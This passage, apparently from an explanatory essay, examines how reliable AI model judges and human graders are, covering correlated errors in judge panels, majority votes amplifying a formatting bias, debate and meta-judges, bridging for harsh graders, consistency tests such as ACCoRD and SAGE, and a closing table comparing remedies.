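independent judges. With ρ = 0 every judge counts in full, and with ρ = 1 the whole panel counts as one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 judges. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, when nine independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and independent judges would have done that less than once.

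Adding judges of the same kind would hardly help, because n_eff can't rise above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy raised the result only to 72.2%. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered n_eff to 1.93, and having the judges reason step by step made their errors more similar.

In this experiment, the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences that divided them. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority readings. But that can't fully explain the result, because the panel was worth only 1.99 judges on a second task with clearer right answers.

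Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors are more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Ten judges built from small open models were equivalent to about 3.5. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.83, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%). On a set of safety judgements, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

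Anyone who ignores the correlation between judges will be too confident in the results. Hossain and colleagues used their ten-judge panel to compare better and worse answers in many samples of 100 questions. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when they counted every vote as a separate piece of evidence, compared with 52% when they counted each question as one.

All these calculations require knowing which verdicts are errors, so nobody can do them for essays on free will.

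### When a vote makes things worse

A majority vote can even strengthen a shared preference. Soumik gave the five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and bold type. On 30 of these pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. If three judges each choose it 73% of the time, and do so independently, the majority will choose it

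0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27 = 82%

of the time. The human comparison is thin, since one of the two readers was Soumik, but the judges' preference also appeared in the larger set.

The most successful main strategy combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and showed the judge each pair in both orders. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, but the model's net preference for formatted text (the share of pairs where it chose the formatted version minus the share where it chose plain prose) also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. So a remedy can bring a judge's verdicts closer to people's while leaving a bias that people mostly lack.

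Developers can deal with this bias by stripping the formatting before the judge sees the answers. They can't strip out an essay's conclusion, but a panel of judges with opposing views can cancel out bias for or against it if the two sides are about equally biased.

### Debates and meta-judges

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two panel arrangements that go beyond voting. In a debate, one model judges a pair of answers, a critic challenges the verdict, and the judge may revise it, over three rounds. In the other arrangement, a meta-judge reads several models' verdicts and either selects the best one or writes its own.

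The researchers made changes that shouldn't affect the judge's verdict and measured how often it stayed the same. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one answer, or added a statement that most people preferred one of them. They also checked whether the verdict changed when the judge worked through the task first.

Debate made the verdicts less stable in every pairing of models. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed fell from 0.821 to 0.715 after one round and was 0.717 after three. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but it may instead make verdicts more random, which would also lower all these figures. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree, so some judges may have given in to it. Feng and colleagues also found that debate made verdicts less consistent in three of four comparisons,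 whereas simple panels of three models were slightly more consistent than their best member.

Debate did help when the critic was a model altered so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. GPT-4o-mini's stability after three rounds was then 0.831, compared with 0.793 without debate and 0.648 with a copy of itself as critic. But the researchers knew in advance which critic was free of this bias. Adding the altered model to a meta-judge's pool made little difference, because the meta-judge didn't favour its verdicts.

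Meta-judges were about as stable as single judges overall. With all four models in the pool, the published figures allow twelve comparisons between a meta-judge and the same model judging alone. The meta-judge was less affected by a change of order in nine of the twelve, but less affected by the statement about what most people prefer in only three. Every model in the pool saw that statement, so it gave them all the same expectation. Most of these differences are small, but the pattern makes sense if models' habits about order vary enough to partly cancel out, while a shared expectation pushes them in the same direction.

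### Correcting for harsh graders

In a large class, students' marks can depend on which teaching assistant marks their work. Bridging is a way to correct for this. Each assistant marks a separate pile of scripts, plus a few scripts that all the assistants mark. A statistical model then uses the shared scripts to put everyone's marks on a common scale. In the simplest case, if one assistant marks the shared scripts 8 points lower than the others do, the model adds 8 points to each script in that assistant's own pile.

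The full model for grader i and student j is

markᵢⱼ = αᵢ + βᵢ × qualityⱼ + random error

where α is the grader's baseline and β is how steeply the grader's marks rise with quality. A low α means a harsh grader, and a high β means a grader who spreads marks widely, as Bar and Zussman's Republican professors did.

The method worked well on the midterm exam of an introductory politics course at an American university. Three teaching assistants marked every exam, so the average of their marks could serve as a benchmark for each assistant's marks. A single assistant's mark put the typical student 22.5 places too high or too low among 135. In simulations that kept only one assistant's mark for most students, a handful of shared scripts cut this error by more than half and added less than 10% to the marking workload. Even one shared script was usually enough, because most of the error came from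 one assistant who was stricter than the others but ranked students in much the same order.

Bridging can't remove an expectation that all the graders share. Suppose they all reward conformity, as in the toy formula from the first section. What the shared scripts reveal is then

markᵢⱼ = αᵢ + βᵢ × (0.6 × qualityⱼ + 0.4 × conformityⱼ) + random error

and the model has no way to separate the two terms in brackets. It treats their sum as the student's quality. The test on the politics exam couldn't have revealed this problem either, because it counted the three assistants' average as the fair mark.

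Bridging assumes that graders broadly agree about which work is better, so it can also go wrong when they have opposite expectations. In the first section's example, one grader gave the better essay 0.62 and a grader from the other camp gave it 0.86. If this were the only shared script and the model corrected only for harshness, it would add 0.24 to all of the first grader's marks. The worse essay, which that grader had overrated at 0.66, would rise to 0.90, although the second grader would have given it 0.34. Before using bridging on essays with opposing conclusions, a department should include shared scripts from both sides and check that the graders rank them similarly.

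### Consistency without an answer key

A different approach is to look for contradictions. In ACCoRD, the consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, Cooper and colleagues ask one copy of a model for the probability of a claim A and another copy for the probability that A and B are both true. Let A be "people have free will" and B be "determinism is true". In every possible case where both are true, A is true, so

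P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

If the model gives a probability of 0.40 for A and 0.55 for both together, the researchers can see that it has made a mistake without knowing anything about free will. A separate copy of the model answers each question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit its first. ACCoRD has 18 types of constraint, some of which concern orders of preference instead of probabilities.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a stricter form of this check:

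max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

To be consistent, a model that gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.7 must give "A and B" a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. The lower limit holds because A has a 0.2 probability of being false and B has a 0.3 probability, so the probability that either is false is at most 0.5.

Passing such checks doesn't make a view correct. One model might give free will a probability of 0.90 and free will together with determinism 0.80, while another gives 0.10 and 0.05. Both satisfy P(A) ≥ P(A and B), but the same evidence can't justify both. A model that answered 0.5 to both questions would also pass. *BaRDa* (2023), a dataset that tests models' factual beliefs separately from their reasoning, includes a similar measure of how well a model's beliefs fit together "regardless of what those beliefs are". Cooper and colleagues therefore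 use inconsistency mainly as a warning that a model's reasoning on a topic can't be trusted.

A grader can also apply an expected answer consistently, for example by taking three marks off every essay that omits the consequence argument. Consistency checks would miss this, but they would catch a grader who accepted appeals to intuition from one side of a dispute and rejected them from the other. ACCoRD doesn't test grading, because it asks models for opinions rather than grades, but a similar test of graders wouldn't need an answer key either.

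### Leaving the contested part out

DTBench avoids the problem by scoring only its 407 questions with right answers, not its 130 about attitudes. It covers Newcomb's problem and cases in which a model deals with copies of itself. A scored question might be what evidential decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is right 99% of the time. The theory judges a choice by what it is evidence for, so the right answer is to take only one box. A committed two-boxer would agree that the theory recommends this.

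Epoch AI notes that random guessing would score 40%, so a score of 70% is only halfway between guessing and a perfect score. A second expert checked every answer. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right, so the test can no longer be used to distinguish the best models.

On the 407 questions, the expected answer is correct, so rewarding it does no harm. But a model's score on them doesn't show whether it would mark a one-boxing essay fairly.

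### Assessing judges without human labels

Feng and colleagues test the consistency of judges themselves. Their test, SAGE, uses no human labels because they consider them expensive and often unreliable. Each of its 650 questions has six answers, which make 15 pairs, and the judge sees every pair in both orders.

SAGE measures the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the two answers are shown in the opposite order. It also measures the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, no ranking fits, and at least one of those preferences must be wrong. The judge has therefore made at least as many errors as the number of changes needed.

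Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 models, all of which are now out of date. It gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when they all came from a single capable model. On questions with known answers, less consistent judges were also less accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the first inconsistency rate and 0.88 for the second.

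That result is useful for choosing between judges, but it may not hold for contested questions. Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more knowledgeable, which would produce this correlation on questions where knowledge leads to the right answer. And a judge can get a perfect SAGE score with a terrible standard. If it always preferred the longer answer, its verdicts would never depend on the order in which it saw the answers, and they would form a consistent ranking. A judge that ranked essays by how closely they matched its expected answer would also get a perfect score.

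On SAGE, human graders gave inconsistent verdicts on 15% of the easier pairs and 33% of the harder ones. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence against treating human judgement as a gold standard. However, they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so they counted disagreement between people as inconsistency. On a contested question, such disagreement may be reasonable, and a judge whose verdicts are always consistent could be applying one side's standard every time.

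### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric with criteria about content | Differences over what earns marks | The rubric writer's expected answer, which every grader now applies |
| Rubric with criteria about reasoning | Marks for merely mentioning the standard points | Graders' own views of which objections matter and which steps convince |
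| Reference answer | Mistakes about facts that anyone can check | The reference writer's conclusion and choice of arguments |
| Average or vote | Individual slips | Shared expectations, which a vote can strengthen |
| Panel with opposite views | Preference for one conclusion, if the camps balance | Expectations about form or objections that both camps share |
| Debate between model judges | Bias about order, if the critic is known to be free of it | Most biases, often with less stable verdicts |
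| Meta-judge | Some of the effect of answer order | Expectations planted in every judge |
| Bridging | Harshness and differences in how graders use the scale | Shared expectations, and opposite views about which work is better |
| Hiding names and stripping formatting | Bias about the author or the layout | Bias about the conclusion and the argument |
| Consistency tests | Contradictory verdicts, if developers reject judges that give them | Coherent standards that are wrong |
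| Scoring only questions with right answers | Reliance on graders' opinions | The contested questions, which go ungraded |
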